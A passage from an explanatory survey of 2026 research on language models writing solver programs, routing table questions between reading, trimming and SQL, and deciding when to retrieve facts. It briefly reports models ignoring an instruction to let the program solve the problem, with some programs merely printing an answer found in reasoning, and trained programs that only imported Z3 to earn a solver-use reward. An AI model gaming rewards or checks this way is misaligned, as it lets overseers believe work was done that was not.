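Reasoning models asked to write a program that solves a problem often also work on the answer themselves. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines the chains of thought that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote before 2,000 programs for scheduling, logic-grid and block problems. The instructions told the models to let the program find the answer, but in 85 percent of cases they worked on it in their reasoning, using about a quarter of their reasoning tokens.

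Most of the programs then solved the problem again from the beginning. About 9 percent of those that ran reused something from the reasoning, such as the order in which to visit people, and a few only printed an answer that the model had already found. Nineteen of the programs that only printed an answer printed a wrong one. Someone who checks only whether the output is correct can't tell a program that only prints an answer from one that searches for it.

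The answer in the reasoning was wrong in 2 to 13 percent of the cases that Amonkar and colleagues could check, depending on the model. In about a third of those wrong cases, a program that searched independently found the right answer, so it could correct at most about four answers in every hundred. When the reasoning was right, up to 7 percent of programs still gave a wrong answer. The solver's gains and losses therefore roughly cancel on problems of this size.

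The duplicated effort was easy to remove in some cases. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, places, clock times and travel times in scheduling problems with placeholders and gave the real values only to the finished program. Without those values, the models couldn't work out the answers themselves, so they spent 97 percent fewer tokens on solving, and accuracy didn't fall. This requires a problem whose values can be separated from its structure, as in calendar scheduling. In a word problem, the model first has to work out what each number means.

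### Checking the translation itself

A correct answer is weak evidence of a correct translation, especially for yes-or-no questions. Sun and Meel measured this by training Qwen3.5-9B to write solver programs for puzzles built from logical formulas. Because they knew the original formula, they could use Z3 to check whether the model's formula was equivalent, meaning that no assignment makes one true and the other false. They rewarded the model for an equivalent formula as well as for the right answer.

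With both rewards, the model got 97.2 percent of new puzzles right, against 93.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger model without this training. Without the reward for the formula, accuracy was 91.2 percent but only 80.6 percent of the formulas matched, so roughly one answer in ten was right despite a wrong translation. Some programs only imported Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the small reward for using the solver. The model's advantage over Sonnet 5 did not extend to Enigmata, a broader set of puzzles that it had not trained on, where it scored 59.9 percent and Sonnet 5 scored 72.5 percent.

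Outside training there is usually no original formula to compare with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't need one and tests it on 227 rules from two Texas legal codes. A model translates each rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system tries to find the step that went wrong and repair it.

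*FormalRx* (2026), which sorts translation errors into 28 kinds, points out that translating a formula back into English can hide the original mistake. In the golf puzzle, a model that always takes a smaller number to mean a lower finish will translate `pos[Joe] < pos[Dan]` back as "Joe finished below Dan" and then write the same wrong line again, so the two formulas will match.

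## Questions about tables

A database query is also a formalisation, and like a faulty logic program, a query that names the wrong column can run without an error. But a model can often read the table directly instead of writing a query. Whether it should depends mainly on how long the table is and what the question asks for.

Yuxiang Wang, Junhao Gan and Jianzhong Qi built the table router *TableRoute* at the University of Melbourne. They explain it with this table and the question "How many Australian teams scored above 10?"

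| Team | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne City | Australia | 12 |
| Sydney FC | Australia | 15 |
| Perth Glory | Australia | 8 |
| Auckland FC | New Zealand | 14 |
| Wellington Phoenix | New Zealand | 11 |

The answer is two. A system can reach it by three routes:

- Read the whole table. Software writes the table out as text, and the model finds the right rows and counts them.
- Cut the table down. The system keeps only the rows and columns that seem relevant, here perhaps the three Australian teams, and the model answers from those.
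- Write a query or program. In SQL, the standard language for databases, the model would write `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM teams WHERE Country = 'Australia' AND Score > 10`, and the database would return 2.

To write a query, the model needs to see only the column names and a few sample values, so the table can have a million rows. But if the query counts rows that match "Australia" and the table uses "AUS", it returns 0 with no sign of a mistake. A model reading the whole table would probably notice the abbreviation, but it might lose count in a long table.

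### Why length and operation matter

A model only has to find one row to look up Perth Glory's score, but it has to get every row right to count the Australian teams, so counting gets harder as the table grows. *TableRoute* measured this with three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models read whole tables, their accuracy on questions that only required looking up a value fell from 78.5 percent on tables of up to 2,048 tokens to 68.7 percent on tables of more than 6,144. On questions that required counting, summing or averaging, it fell from 74.7 to 44.9 percent.

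A program can count perfectly in a table of any length, but it needs a table with a regular layout. *SciTaRC* (2026) tests models on tables from scientific papers, which often have irregular layouts. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 69.3 percent of the questions correctly when it reasoned in text and 36.1 percent when it wrote programs.

### What goes wrong

*TableRoute* reports the causes of 200 failures, sorted by hand, at each of three table sizes. Short tables had fewer than 4,000 tokens, long ones still fitted in the model's *context window* (the most text it can take in at once), and very large ones did not fit. The failures came from existing systems, including ones that read the table, explored it with tools or wrote SQL. The table shows the percentage of failures with each cause.

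| First cause of the failure | Short | Long | Very large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the question to the wrong column, value or condition | 44 | 31 | 52 | 42 |
| Calculated or counted wrongly | 24 | 28 | see below | 17 |
| Missed the relevant rows or cells | 17 | 26 | see below | 14 |
| Cut the table down wrongly or wrote a faulty program | 7 | 11 | 41 | 20 |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

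On very large tables a program does the searching and counting, so the researchers classed any mistakes there as faulty programs. The largest cause of mistakes overall was matching the question to the wrong part of the table, and this was most common where programs did the work, so changing the route doesn't fix it. A model that takes "Australian" to refer to the wrong column will probably make the same mistake whether it reads the table or queries it.

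These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each system made a given mistake. The categories also overlap. A program with the wrong filter could count as a faulty program or as a misread question, so the split between 52 and 41 depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

### TableRoute's rule, step by step

TableRoute starts by *grounding* the question, or matching its words to columns and values in the table. The model receives a short profile of the table, with the column names and types and up to five sample values and five rows. From this it proposes that "Australian" means Country = Australia and that "above 10" means Score > 10. Software then checks that each column exists, the types fit and the condition can run. The country condition matches three rows and the score condition matches four, so TableRoute keeps both.

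This check removed about a quarter of the proposals on WikiTQ, a benchmark of mostly short tables. It can't catch a condition on the wrong column. If the table also listed the country where each match took place, a condition on that column would pass too. Conditions that match no rows stay in as hints, because the table may spell the value differently. On WikiTQ, 30 percent of the surviving conditions matched no rows.

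The same model call lists the operations the question needs. The light operations are choosing columns, filtering rows and finding a neighbouring row. The heavy ones are sorting, taking the top few, arithmetic and aggregating, which includes counting. One heavy operation makes the whole question heavy, so the Australian question, which needs filtering and counting, is heavy. This grouping fits the measurements only loosely, since filtering, a light operation, lost 17 points between short and long tables, while sorting, a heavy one, lost 13.

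If the whole prompt doesn't fit in the context window, the model writes a program. Otherwise the system applies the length threshold described earlier, which depends on the model and type of question, and cuts down only the tables that exceed it.

The limits for Llama 3.3 are 4,352 tokens for light questions and 3,328 for heavy ones, so Llama would read the small table above in full. If the table had 4,000 tokens, the system would shorten it for the counting question but would still have Llama read all of it to look up Perth Glory's score. On every route, the model also receives the conditions that passed the check.

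### The confidence bound behind the limit

The researchers set the table-length limits using questions kept out of the tests. Llama answered 74.0 percent correctly on tables of up to 2,048 tokens, and the permitted loss was 10 points, so its target was 64.0 percent. They sorted the questions by table length and grouped them into bins of at least 50. Starting with the shortest tables, they accepted each bin in which they could be confident that Llama's true accuracy was at least 64 percent. They stopped at the first bin that failed and set the limit at the top of the last accepted bin.

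They can't simply use the score in each bin, because luck can raise a score on 50 questions by several points. They use the *Clopper–Pearson lower bound* instead. For *k* right answers out of *n*, it is the accuracy *L* at which a model would get *k* or more right exactly 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *L*ⁱ (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from *k* to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *n*. If the true accuracy were below *L*, a score this good would be even less likely.

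Suppose a bin has 50 questions and Llama gets 37 right, or 74 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 64 percent would get at least 37 right about 9 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out that accuracy. The bound is 61.9 percent, so the bin fails. If Llama gets 40 right, the chance of a 64 percent model doing at least that well is about 1 percent, the bound is 68.4 percent and the bin passes.

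In a bin of 50 questions, passing takes at least 38 right answers, or 76 percent. That is more than Llama scored on short tables, so the margin for luck cancels the 10-point allowance. Even if Llama lost no accuracy on longer tables, it would fail such a bin more than half the time, and one failure ends the range. In a bin of 500, about 68 percent would be enough. Because the rule is cautious about small samples, some of its limits may be too low.

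The bound also applies only to questions like those used to set it. In the researchers' own measurements, Llama got 65.8 percent right when reading tables of more than 6,144 tokens. On WTQ-L, a benchmark whose tables average 3,819 tokens, it got 40.2 percent right with the whole table in its prompt. Evidently, some tables can be much harder to read than others of similar length, and a token limit doesn't reflect this.

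### How much choosing a route could gain

The researchers measured the possible gain with GPT-4o-mini before testing their own rule. They used WTQ-L for long tables and, for very large ones, BirdQA, whose tables average 5.7 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Long tables (WTQ-L) | Very large tables (BirdQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Always read the whole table | 58.1 | impossible |
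| Always cut the table down | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Always write a program | not tested | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini chooses the route | 60.4 | 66.8 |
| Run several routes, then pick an answer | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Oracle | 69.1 | 77.6 |

The oracle beat the best fixed route by 11.0 points on the long tables and 7.9 on the very large ones, although an oracle overstates what a real router could gain. Self-routing gained 2.3 points on the long tables and lost 2.9 on the very large ones. If GPT-4o-mini was choosing between the two routes with scores on the very large tables, sending a random 37 percent of the questions to the weaker route would also have scored 66.8 percent. Running several routes did better than self-routing on both sets of tables, but it used about four times as many tokens as a single route and didn't beat always writing a program on BirdQA.

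### TableRoute's results

The next table gives the average accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-72B, in percent. The strongest competitor on WikiTQ was RoT, which reads a table row by row. On WTQ-L it was TALON, a team of agents with tools, and on BirdQA it was DeepEye-SQL, which writes and revises queries.

| | WikiTQ (mostly short) | WTQ-L (mostly long) | BirdQA (mostly very large) |
|---|---|---|---|
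| Number of questions | 4,344 | 336 | 314 |
| Strongest competitor | 76.7 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| TableRoute | 78.8 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
| TableRoute without the checked conditions | 76.3 | 63.8 | 70.8 |
| Always read | 75.2 | 41.0 | impossible |
| Always cut down | 73.8 | 61.3 | not tested |
| Always write a program | 64.6 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

TableRoute won by 2.1, 3.2 and 5.3 points on the three benchmarks. Its lead on WTQ-L came mostly from the runs with Llama, where it beat its strongest competitor by 7.5 points. With GPT-4o-mini, it led by 0.6 points, or two questions out of 336. With the newer GPT-5-mini, its leads on the three benchmarks were 0.8, 1.7 and 3.5 points.

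The system also uses far fewer tokens than TALON, its closest competitor on long tables. It used 7,300 tokens per question on WTQ-L, where TALON used 64,100, and 24,600 on BirdQA, where TALON used 160,400. These totals include grounding the question but not the one-time use of 10 million tokens to set the limits.

### Separating routing from grounding

Without the checked conditions, TableRoute falls slightly behind the strongest competitor on WikiTQ and WTQ-L. On BirdQA its lead shrinks from 5.3 points to 0.4, so this grounding accounts for 4.9 points of the gain. This makes sense because most BirdQA tables are too big for the model to read, so the router has almost no choice to make.

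As intended, grounding also seems to reduce how often a system matches the question to the wrong part of the table. This mistake caused 34.5 percent of TableRoute's errors on BirdQA, compared with 52 percent of the errors sampled from other systems on very large tables. Since TableRoute also made fewer errors overall, a rough calculation suggests that such mistakes fell from about 16 to about 8 per hundred questions.

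Routing matters more on long tables, but its effect is harder to isolate. On WTQ-L, TableRoute scored 6.3 points higher than always cutting the table down. But on BirdQA, always writing programs got exactly the same score as DeepEye-SQL on its own, which suggests that the fixed routes ran without the checked conditions. If so, the 6.3-point gain includes the benefit of grounding as well as routing.

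A cleaner test gave several routers the same checked conditions and the same three routes, with GPT-5-mini as the model.

| Router | WikiTQ | WTQ-L |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| A language model chooses | 82.0 | 68.8 |
| Trained classifier | 82.2 | 69.0 |
| TableRoute | 82.5 | 69.6 |
| Oracle | 84.9 | 76.2 |

TableRoute beat a router that used only length by 1.1 points on WTQ-L, or about four questions. This closed a seventh of the gap between the length-only router and the oracle. The advantage rose to 2.7 points on long tables with heavy questions, where the rule should help most.

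Precise limits didn't matter much either. On WTQ-L, with the three older models, one limit for every model and question gave 66.1 percent. Separate limits for each model gave 66.9 percent, and separate limits for light and heavy questions as well gave 67.6. Limits borrowed from the other two models gave 67.3. Having a model read the whole table gave only 41.0 percent, so most of the benefit of routing comes from the crude decision not to do that with long tables.

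### Other table routers

*TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a second router from November 2026 with almost the same name. Its software uses fixed rules to find the conditions in a question, calculates statistics over every matching row and puts the results in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to write a program. For "What is the average price of Toyota cars made after 2015?", it would add a line with the count, mean, minimum and maximum for the 1,284 matching cars. If the question contains no wording that suggests a calculation, such as "average" or "how many", or if the statistics don't match its wording, the model instead gets about 2,000 tokens of relevant rows and column summaries.

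They tested three small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Method | TQA-Bench (lookups) | BirdQA-R (database questions) | DataBench (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 75.9 | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Always give rows | 79.8 | 24.7 | 32.5 |
| Prefer statistics | 64.0 | 35.5 | 40.8 |

The router beat both simpler policies on only one benchmark, but it was never far behind the better of them, which is useful when the questions aren't known in advance. It did worse when Bolourani and colleagues mixed seven kinds of question about the TQA-Bench tables, scoring 44.2 percent against 49.0 for always giving rows. It was far ahead on counting, with 47.1 percent against 25.4, but 20 points behind on averages and 25 behind on differences. The researchers trace these losses to statistics that were computed correctly but on the wrong rows or the wrong column,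 the same grounding problem that the *TableRoute* analysis found.

In another experiment, they tested how much computed statistics help when models already have exactly the rows they need. Nearly all of the 45 questions were counts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 40 percent correctly from the rows alone and 80 percent when the prompt also contained the statistics. The newer Qwen3.5-9B answered 86.7 percent correctly from the rows alone and 93.3 percent with the statistics. The statistics often included the answer itself, so the newer model's score without them is the more interesting result.

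Two other systems from 2026 suggest that routing is the smaller part of the gain. In *Semantic Triplet Restoration*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026) rewrite each cell as a short fact that includes its full row and column headings, such as "2023.Q1, revenue, 100". A simple router then decides whether the model needs the whole table, part of it or only its dimensions. They credit most of their improvement to the rewriting, which helps a model match a number to the right heading.

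*MATA* (Hyeon, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model always reasons in text, and a small classifier chooses whether it tries Python or SQL next. If the two answers agree, the system skips the remaining method. On one benchmark, Mistral-7B scored 86.1 percent with this system and 63.9 percent with the best competing method. With GPT-4o, the system scored 90.3 percent and the best competitor 95.1, and it was also slightly behind with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are old models now, and such a system would probably help newer ones even less.

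Routing can also happen within the query route. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a fast model writes 32 candidate queries for a question and groups those that return the same result. A slower agent takes over on about half the questions. It can choose one of the candidates, or explore the database and write its own query.

### What longer context windows change

Current models can take in far more than the tables that TableRoute cuts down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of a million tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the same figure for OpenAI's model. The average BirdQA table is still nearly six times too long for that window, but tables with up to a million rows raise the average. The smallest table has 25 rows, so some would now fit. Nearly 9 percent of the WTQ-L questions went to the program route because they were too long for the model's window, although the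 largest WTQ-L table has only 517 rows. None of these questions should need that route with a million-token window.

A model may miscount the entries in a table even when the table fits in its context window. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 whole documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. The model scored 93 to 95 percent at every length on a benchmark that mostly asks for planted facts, but its score fell from 71.8 to 47.9 percent on one that asks for totals over many entries. With TableRoute's 10-point allowance, GPT-5.4 would have no limit for lookups in this range and a limit of between 20,000 and 40,000 tokens for counting, which is about ten times Llama's but a small part of the window. This estimate is rough because there were only 30 counting questions at each length, and the model had to classify each entry before counting, which most table questions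 don't require.

Other tests found that using the whole input is harder than finding something in it. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to find a run of words that met certain conditions in a list of 128,000 tokens. Most models did worse when asked for every such run than when asked for any one, even though the list contained only one, so the right answer was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when asked for every run.

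Access to tools helps on long inputs. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested Opus 4.6 on questions about totals, and its score fell below 20 on the longest inputs, which had up to a million tokens. Two agents that used the same model but could work with the input as a file scored 25 to 29 points higher on average. One of the agents was the researchers' own product.

Longer windows also expose a weakness in TableRoute's rule, which sends a table to a program only if the table doesn't fit in the window. With a million-token window, a counting question about a 900,000-token table would go to the route that cuts the table down. The model would read the whole table to plan the cut, whereas a query could count the rows without the model reading them.

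Caching weakens the cost objection to reading whole tables. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so one question about a million-token table would cost $8. Each further question costs about 20 cents if the table stays in the provider's cache, which stores text the model has already processed. At the same prices, TableRoute's 24,600 tokens per BirdQA question would cost about 20 cents or more.

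## Looking facts up or answering from memory

Unlike questions about a table, most factual questions come with nothing to read, so the system can either let the model answer from memory or first search for text that contains the answer. Searching helps most when the model lacks the fact, and the results can make the answer worse when the model has already memorized it.

*X-Router* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical form of retrieval. It splits documents into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, so that a sentence cut off in one passage usually appears whole in the next. For each question, one search finds the 20 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and another finds 40 that share words with the question. The system keeps eight relevant passages that don't repeat each other and adds up to 1,800 tokens of them to the prompt. Web search works similarly, except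 that a search engine picks the passages.

### Why a fact may be missing

Recent events and private data are missing from a model because they were never in its training text. A model may also lack facts that were in that text but appeared too rarely for it to learn them.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on PopQA, 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15 percent right, one with 20 billion got 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19 percent.

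Newer models show the same pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and on how much the training text covered the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models invented references that followed a template, and at the top, more size made little difference. Larger models could recall less-cited work, so increasing size extends what a model knows but still leaves gaps. The curve explained about 60 percent of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it.

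### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that storing more facts takes more parameters. In their setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings. Each setting gives one fixed set of answers, so a model design that can learn any set of facts needs at least as many settings as there are possible sets. Taking logarithms gives

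*P* ≥ (*N* / *b*) × Σ log₂ *V*ₐ,

where *N* is the number of names, *V*ₐ is the number of values that attribute *a* can take, and the sum runs over the attributes.

Their experiments used invented people with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four facts about one person takes about 31 bits, the sum of the base-2 logarithms of these numbers. Trained models seem to store about 2 bits per parameter, so each person would need at least about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. The small models they trained from scratch needed about 8 parameters for each additional fact, twice this minimum.

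At 31 bits each, the same four facts about eight billion people would take about 125 billion parameters. The largest models could hold that much if they stored nothing else, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why they miss rare facts. The more likely explanation is that facts compete for space with everything else a model learns, and training favours whatever appears often.

A second theorem covers models that can query a database. A transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people, and its size depends only on the number of attributes. It has to recognise which attribute the question asks for, write the matching query, copy the name into it and copy out the returned value. Copying works equally well for names the model has never seen.

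In the experiments, models with a database still memorised the facts when there were few. Beyond about 1,000 facts, they learned to write general queries, and adding facts no longer required a larger model.

The first theorem describes the worst case, in which no fact helps to predict another. Odonnat (2026) reports, in slides for a talk with the same title, that models need fewer parameters when facts are correlated. The second theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and it assumes that questions have a fixed wording and that the database always returns the right value. The theorems show where facts can be stored, but because web search often returns the wrong page, they don't show whether a given search will help.

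The slides also compare two ways of giving new facts to existing Llama and SmolLM models. Training the models to memorise the facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Training them to use the database took far fewer steps and largely preserved their scores.

The better training methods that let general models do without calculators and planners may help much less with recalling rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry skills such as reasoning, and those that handle language. New methods can fit the same skills into fewer parameters, but a fact still takes up at least as much space as the information in it. This argument depends on the division being roughly right, and the division is a simplification, since nobody can identify the three groups in a real model.

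### Two early rules for when to search

Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped with rare subjects but could hurt large models on popular ones, because the retrieved passage was sometimes misleading. Their *adaptive retrieval* therefore searches only when the popularity of the question's subject is below a threshold. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10 percent and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

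The popularity rule has an obvious weakness, because a question about a famous person can ask for an obscure fact, such as a cousin's name. Mallen and colleagues also found that the kind of fact mattered. For example, models correctly answered many questions about a subject's country regardless of the subject's popularity, probably by guessing from clues such as the subject's name.

*Adaptive-RAG*, a 2024 method from Jeong, Baek and colleagues, bases the choice on the question's complexity instead. A small language model, T5-large, sorts questions into those that need no retrieval, one search or several. It learned from labels based on the results of several retrieval systems on six public question sets.

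Wu and colleagues retrained this classifier to make a yes-or-no decision about web search and tested it on 500 requests to describe something, such as "National Guards" or "CDA01". With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answering, the classifier selected web search for 348 requests, and the answers scored 71 out of 100. The model scored 61 with no searches and 76 when it always searched, so searching for 348 requests picked at random would also have scored about 71. Results for four other models were similar. The requests were worded identically apart from the name, so they could hardly be distinguished by complexity, and the classifier was trained on only about 400 examples.

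### Why a model did better when it didn't search

Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested retrieval on mathematics, where a model mostly needs a method but might lack a formula or theorem. They compared three approaches with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model:

- a chain of thought with no retrieval
- one fixed search before the model starts, using the problem itself as the query
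- searches on demand, in which the model can stop partway through its reasoning, write a query and continue with the results

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the approaches scored 82.1, 75.8 and 83.2 percent. On MATH-500, a harder set, they scored 44.2, 42.4 and 50.6 percent. The fixed search did worst on both, which fits the idea that unrequested text is distracting.

The paper's full title ends "but mostly if it's not used" because, on MATH-500, the on-demand model got 63.7 percent right when it chose not to search. Shakya and colleagues compare this with 44.2 percent for plain chain of thought. But the model searched for 14 percent of the easiest problems and 60 percent of the hardest, so those it answered without searching were easier than average. The paper's counts allow a comparison on the same problems.

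| Problems | Number | No retrieval (%) | Search on demand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, model didn't search | 306 | 53 | 64 |
| MATH-500, model searched | 194 | 30 | 30 |
| GSM8K, model didn't search | 1,227 | 82 | 84 |
| GSM8K, model searched | 92 | 79 | 68 |

Nearly half of the 19.5 points therefore came from the easier problems. The other 10 points or so are a real difference between the two runs, but retrieved text can't have caused it, because the model retrieved nothing for these problems. Shakya and colleagues think the option to search makes the model reflect on what it knows. The difference could also come from the prompt, which was worded differently from the plain one. Testing a second plain prompt with no mention of search would have helped to separate these two explanations.

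When the model did search on MATH-500, the results corrected 25 answers and spoiled 25. On GSM8K they corrected 6 and spoiled 16.

In one case, retrieval helped the model factor *x*⁸ + 3*x*⁴ − 4. Without retrieval, the model assumed that *x*⁴ + 4 has no factors and got the wrong answer. With retrieval, it searched for "factor *x*⁴ + 4 over integers (Sophie Germain)", found the identity and answered correctly. Since the query already named the identity, the model may have needed a reminder more than a new fact.

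### Was each search needed, useful and worth its cost?

Whether to search depends on the individual question, and average scores can hide bad choices. Wu and colleagues ran every question with no search, with a forced search and with the model free to choose, then judged each search in three ways:

- It was *necessary* if the model's answer without it fell below an acceptable score.
- Its *utility* was the score with search minus the score without.
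- It was *affordable* if the gain justified the cost. With a budget of *K* searches, the best use is the *K* questions with the largest gains.

Search can raise a model's score by at most the difference between its unaided score and a perfect one. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the seven models. For descriptions and real users' questions, the score is the percentage of claims in the answer that GPT-4o judged correct after checking the web.

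| Task and model | Never search | Always search | Model chooses | Share it searched (%) | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 76 | 72 | 30 | 81 |
| Descriptions, GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 | 32 | 94 |
| Real users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B | 53 | 45 | 57 | 38 | 66 |
| Real users' questions, GPT-5.5 | 85 | 87 | 87 | 32 | 94 |
| Short factual questions, GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 76 | 76 | 100 | 79 |
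| Short factual questions, GPT-5.5 | 65 | 57 | 66 | 49 | 76 |

The hindsight score in the last column takes the better of two scores for each question, so it overstates what a real system could achieve. For GPT-5.5's descriptions, searching made almost no difference on average, and much of the 8-point gap between always searching and the hindsight score could be random variation.

GPT-OSS-120B chose fairly well when to search but searched too rarely. On descriptions, it searched on 30 percent of requests, which raised its score from 61 to 72. Searching on the same number of requests chosen at random would have raised it to about 66. In a repeat with Perplexity as the search engine, 79 of its 144 searches helped, but it skipped 94 requests for which a search would have helped. Other models hardly varied their choice. On descriptions, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never searched and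 Llama 3.2 always did.

Models were also poor at reporting whether they needed help, and their reports changed with the wording of the question. Most models overspent their search budgets even when Wu and colleagues told them the price of a search, the budget and how many searches they had left. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none kept to the budget.

A small classifier that read the model's hidden state predicted need better than most models' own reports did. When only a fifth of the descriptions could be searched, it chose which ones to search better than five of the six open models, but only by 1 to 3 points. Predicting utility was much harder because it also depends on what the search engine will return. Any router that runs before the search has this problem, since even perfect knowledge of what the model lacks wouldn't tell it whether a good page exists.

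### Separate decisions for evidence and reasoning

A question may need a missing fact, several steps of reasoning, both or neither. *X-Router* makes two yes-or-no choices, which give four routes: answer directly, retrieve, reason, or retrieve and reason. Wang and colleagues trained it with Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, by running all four routes on 500 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They scored each route with

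*U* = quality − *λ*₁ × tokens − *λ*₂ × milliseconds,

where quality runs from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.00001. A thousand extra tokens or one extra second therefore costs one point out of 100. The route with the highest *U* supplies both labels. For example, if only the two routes with retrieval answer a question correctly, the cheaper one normally wins, and the labels are "retrieve" and "don't reason". If all four fail, the direct answer usually wins because it is cheapest, so the label "needs nothing" covers hopeless questions as well as easy ones.

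Two small networks each learn to predict the labels from a single measurement. The retrieval network uses the spread of the retrieved passages' relevance scores divided by their average. If a few passages score far above the rest, the search has probably found something specific. The reasoning network uses the model's average uncertainty about the words of a draft answer.

The retrieval measurement shows whether the search went well, but not whether the model already knew the answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar benchmark, retrieval was the right choice for 32 percent of questions. The network chose retrieval for 40 percent of questions and was right in 40 percent of those cases, only slightly better than chance.

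The table gives F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for the first three benchmarks and accuracy for the others, both in percent. The oracle picks the route with the highest *U*.

| Benchmark | Direct | Retrieve | Reason | Both | Router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 24.3 | 52.7 | 18.0 | 32.9 | 52.9 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.8 | 41.0 | 18.3 | 32.7 | 42.3 | 58.8 |
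| FiQA (finance) | 13.3 | 22.4 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 61.0 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 33.4 | 27.8 | 61.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 76.2 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 56.6 | 54.8 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 58.8 | 76.2 |

The router beat the best fixed route on each benchmark by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. The largest gain, on MedQA, is probably luck. There the router used an average of one token more per question than answering directly, or about 500 extra tokens over 500 questions. Reasoning uses about 230 extra tokens per question and retrieval far more, so the router could have sent only a few questions to either, too few to explain a gain of 11 questions.

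The router looks better across all six benchmarks. It averages 51.6, against 42.5 for always retrieving, the best single route overall, although these averages mix two kinds of score. The router was trained only on HotpotQA, so it can't have learned the style of the other five. A single classifier that used the same two measurements to choose among the four routes did worse than the router on every benchmark, scoring 32.4 percent on GSM8K against the router's 62.8. This supports treating evidence and reasoning as separate decisions, at least for routers this simple.

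Wang and colleagues report that their method used up to 86 percent fewer tokens than other adaptive methods. On HotpotQA, it used 15 percent fewer tokens than always retrieving.

### Missing facts and misleading pages

On HotpotQA, retrieval more than doubled the direct-answer score of 24.3, while reasoning without retrieval lowered it to 18.0. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which penalises long answers even when they contain the right name. But reasoning can only combine facts the model already has or use related facts to make a good guess.

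Reasoning can stop a model from giving an answer it gets right without reasoning. One HotpotQA question asks what the commander of the Twelfth United States Army Group was the first chairman of. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-7B correctly gave "Joint Chiefs of Staff", but after reasoning without any documents it replied that it had insufficient information.

Retrieval can also make an answer worse when the model could have answered correctly from memory. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue" without search, it described the colour and every claim was correct. With search, it retrieved pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the clubs instead, and only 58 percent of its claims were correct.

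Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions into low, middle and high bands. Of the 350 that were below the high band without search, forcing the model to search moved 154 up and 8 down, a net gain for 42 percent. Of the 150 already in the high band, it moved 48 down, or 32 percent. If all these moves count equally, searching is the better choice when the chance that the model's own answer falls below the high band exceeds 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.42), or about 43 percent. The true threshold is probably lower, because descriptions in the high band can only move down, and some of the 48 would have done so by chance without a search.

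Stronger models know more, so they pass this threshold less often on ordinary questions. Forced searches lowered GPT-5.5's score on short factual questions from 65 to 57, although the search tool gave it only five short snippets. But being stronger doesn't help a model with facts that changed after training. Walters, Chen and Toni found that even GPT-5.6 Luna depended on search for those. A router can often recognise such questions from words like "today" or "current", whatever model it serves, but to recognise a rare fact it has to know what that particular model has learned.

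## Whether the gains hold across mixed benchmarks

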